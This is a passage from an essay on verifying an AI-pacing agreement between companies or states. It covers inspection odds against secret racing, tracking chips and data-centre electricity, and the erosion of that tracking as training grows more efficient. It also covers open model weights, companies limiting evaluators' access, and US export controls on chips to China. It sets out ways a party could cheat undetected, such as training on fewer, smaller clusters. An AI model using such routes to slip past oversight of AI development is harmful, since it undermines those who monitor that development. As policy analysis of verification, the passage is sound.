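Inspection can make restraint worthwhile even for players who don't fear the technology. In the first table, suppose A promises to pace but races in secret, and B has a chance q of finding out in time to race as well. A then expects 4 − 2q from cheating, so keeping its promise, which brings 3, is better if q is above 50 per cent. Inspectors can therefore miss some cheating, but they have to be quick, since a few months may be a company's whole lead. They also have to be much more reliable if winning is worth more. If racing alone brought 10 instead of 4, q would have to be above 87.5 per cent.

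Chips are the easiest thing to check. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company makes. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips is hard to hide because, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, it uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could hide its biological weapons programme in buildings that looked like ordinary laboratories.

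This advantage shrinks as training needs fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the efficiency of AI software keeps doubling 1.33 times a year, the rate Tadepalli estimates. After five years, training the same model would take about 1,000 chips, which use no more electricity than a medium-sized factory. A rule that limits only the biggest data centres would not cover it. Pacing would slow this decline, because much of the efficiency comes from research that companies would hold back. But university researchers and companies outside the agreement would still find some of it.

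Open models are even harder to control. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone with enough chips can train the model further. If a sufficiently capable open model were released before an agreement began, the agreement would have to restrict what people do with the model, which is much harder than counting data centres.

Chip counts also don't show what the chips are being used for. Anthropic's 14-day rule bans using a new model for research on better models but allows it for safety research, and Tech Trenches complains that the company decides which research counts as which. An evaluator inside the company could check this, but thezvi reports that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have secrets to protect. METR had the same difficulty when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. Beijing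 and Washington seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors even that much access, so an agreement between them would probably have to rely on monitoring chips and electricity.

The United States already tracks where its chips go because it restricts their sale. It tightened the rules again on 16 November, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. If so, the controls give Washington time to negotiate from a strong position. But they also give China another reason to make its own chips. American officials can't trace those through export licences, so an agreement could become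 harder to verify the longer the two countries wait.
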